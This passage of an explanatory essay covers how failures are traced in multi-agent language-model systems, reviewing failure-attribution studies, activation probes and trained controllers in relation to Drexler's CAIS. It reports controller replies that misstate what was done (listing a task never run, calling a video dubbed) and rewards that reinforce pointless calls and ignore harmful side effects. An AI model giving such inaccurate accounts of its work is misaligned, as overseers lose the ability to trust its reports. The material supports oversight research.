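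The printed logs can be wrong too. In a third demonstration, the user asks for a detailed description of a picture of dogs on grass. The detector's log lists a bus, an airplane and a person, all with scores above 0.99, but the reply mentions none of them. Shen and colleagues almost certainly pasted in the wrong log. The same three objects appear, with identical boxes and scores, in the log for an airport photograph elsewhere in the paper, and in an earlier version even the file names of the two result images were the same. So although a serious detector failure seems to have been left out of the reply, the example is no evidence about either the detector or the controller. The wrong file name in the zoo plan could be a similar mistake.

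The dog demonstration contains one more definite mistake, which is that the reply lists document question answering among the tasks performed, although neither the plan nor the results include it. A person needs the plan to find this mistake, as with the astronaut video that the controller wrongly described as dubbed. A reply is therefore not a substitute for a log, and a log is reliable only if the program records it automatically.

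### Finding the step that failed

The tiger log has three results, but a long run can have more than a hundred steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the mistake in such logs. They studied systems of several agents, where an agent is a language model with its own role and tools. Their target was the "decisive error", which they define by imagining a correction:

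```
decisive(i, t) = 1   if the run failed, but would have succeeded
                     had agent i acted correctly at step t
decisive(i, t) = 0   otherwise
```

If several errors qualify as decisive, the earliest one counts. Suppose a pose detector returns a useless stick figure at step 2, and an image generator draws a bad picture from it at step 3. If a correct pose would have led to a good picture, the decisive error is at step 2, even though the user notices the problem only at step 3.

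The test set contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which a controller directs agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Its runs have up to 130 steps.

A complete list of steps doesn't make the cause of a failure obvious, even to people. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

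Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. Going step by step was best for naming the faulty step, but was right only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with an average of 11.6 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

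The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. That might be enough for an engineer deciding which part to improve first.

### Progress in 2026

Researchers have since improved considerably on these results, partly with better methods and partly with better models. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GPT-4o but gave it a more careful procedure:

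1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Work out which steps used information from which earlier steps, and trace backwards from the failure.
3. Go forwards again, marking where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. Separately, look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. Choose up to four candidate steps, and judge for each whether correcting it would have rescued the run.

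The second step resembles following the `dep` slots of a HuggingGPT plan backwards, except that GPT-4o has to reconstruct the links from the text. Recording the links in the plan would make this reconstruction unnecessary and remove one source of error.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, instead tried newer models with simple prompts. The table shows how often each approach named the faulty step:

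| Approach | Algorithm-built systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the correct answer to the task | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' procedure | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The newer models did about as well with a simple prompt as GPT-4o did with the elaborate procedure. The comparison is rough. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have used only about half of the failures, including 28 from Magentic-One, so each Magentic-One case changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 named the responsible agent in 82 percent of the Magentic-One cases, which is far more useful than GPT-4o's result of about half, but it missed the exact step in nearly two thirds of them. *ASCon* (2026) reports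 63.9 percent for a model built specifically to trace failures, but on different test data.

Some of the remaining errors arise because Zhang and colleagues' logs contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and other inputs it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) judged that at least 21 percent of the failures in those logs can't be traced reliably without the inputs. They collected 220 new failures with complete records. A language model that could search these records named the faulty step 30 percent of the time, but only 17 percent of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change helped, raised average accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

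A log that contains only results, like the three results for the tiger, leaves out the prompt that the controller received when it chose "tiger". Recording every prompt in full would require little beyond extra storage, but it would also mean keeping more of the users' private information.

Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently from Zhang and colleagues. If a checker misses a mistake it was meant to catch, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang and colleagues would blame the component that made the original mistake, if correcting it would have saved the run. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different answers for the same log. Chen and colleagues' experts, working separately at first, agreed only moderately well about which step was faulty, so no method could be expected to match such labels every time.

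### Controllers trained on final results

A program can still log every call a trained controller such as ToolOrchestra's makes, including the instructions, the price and the answer. But the controller's rule for choosing a model is spread across its weights rather than written down by an engineer.

Drexler wrote in 2019 that reinforcement learning tends to produce black boxes. He still thought it fitted CAIS, and expected developers to use it both for systems that manage others and for systems that do the basic work, as long as each had a focused job. A trained controller is therefore consistent with his report, but people can inspect its decisions only from outside.

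Prompted controllers aren't transparent either, because their choices also depend on their weights. For example, the record of GPT-5's calls as a prompted controller doesn't show whether it relied on GPT-5-mini to save money or because it favoured its own family of models. HuggingGPT's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it makes its choices, since some of them are prewritten in the published code.

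Experiments can help explain a controller's choices when logs can't. An engineer could remove the instruction about cost and see whether GPT-5 still preferred GPT-5-mini. With a trained controller, the engineer could change the prices or the available tools and see whether its choices changed. Correcting any problems these experiments find is harder. Liang and colleagues could improve a prompted controller by editing its documentation, but a trained controller may need new rewards and more training.

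Training on final results also makes individual calls harder to interpret. It rewards every call in a successful run, including the pointless ones, so someone who finds an odd call in the log can't assume it had a purpose. This is a problem for Drexler's idea of watching which services a system uses, because a suspicious pattern could come from a bad plan or just a leftover habit. A reward that measures only success, cost and speed also does nothing to discourage harmful side effects.

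These rewards don't favour readable instructions either. The Conductor writes its subtasks in plain English, which its workers can follow because they are all language models. If models pass vectors to one another instead, as Drexler now expects, people will lose that readable record. As a partial remedy, his 2019 report suggests training another network to extract a particular kind of information from a representation that people can't read.

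Zheng and colleagues did something similar with small open models. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each step as it read a failed run. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the faulty step from those activations. On the algorithm-built systems, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the faulty step at most 14.3 percent of the time when prompted, while the probe identified it 47.6 percent of the time.

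They conclude that the model has the information but does not output it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the probe had trained on labelled failures from the same test set and could have learned where mistakes usually occur. Probes also need a model's activations, which an outside researcher can get for an open model but not for a controller that runs only on a company's servers.

### Compared with one model working alone

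A single general model could answer the question about the tiger without calling another model. It might also write out its reasoning, but it would produce no separate caption to compare with the answer. With separate parts, an engineer can test the captioner on thousands of labelled photographs, replace it if it keeps wrongly reporting zebras, or disconnect it, all without changing the controller. VisProg's developers did similar work when they used its line-by-line records to distinguish badly written programs from mistakes by the vision models.

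Dividing the work among several agents doesn't seem to make failures much harder to trace. Chen and colleagues included 44 failures from SWE-agent, a programming system with a single agent and a set of tools. With complete logs, the accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 29.6 percent for SWE-agent and 30.6 and 30.8 percent for two systems with several agents. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. SWE-agent also records its tool calls, so an investigator has far more evidence than with a model that produces one answer in one pass.

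Using separate models makes a system easier to inspect, but this advantage shrinks as controllers do more of the work themselves. General models can now handle half of HuggingGPT's 24 task types without an expert model, and each call a controller no longer needs means one less entry in the log. Developers may have to keep some specialists only as checks and accept the extra cost.

For the tiger, the program could simply run the classifier and the captioner, compare their answers and hold back the reply if they named different animals. The comparison would need a language model, preferably a different one from the controller, to recognise that "tiger" and "big striped cat" agree. This would add one short call to the request, and the program could show the user any disagreement whatever the controller wrote.
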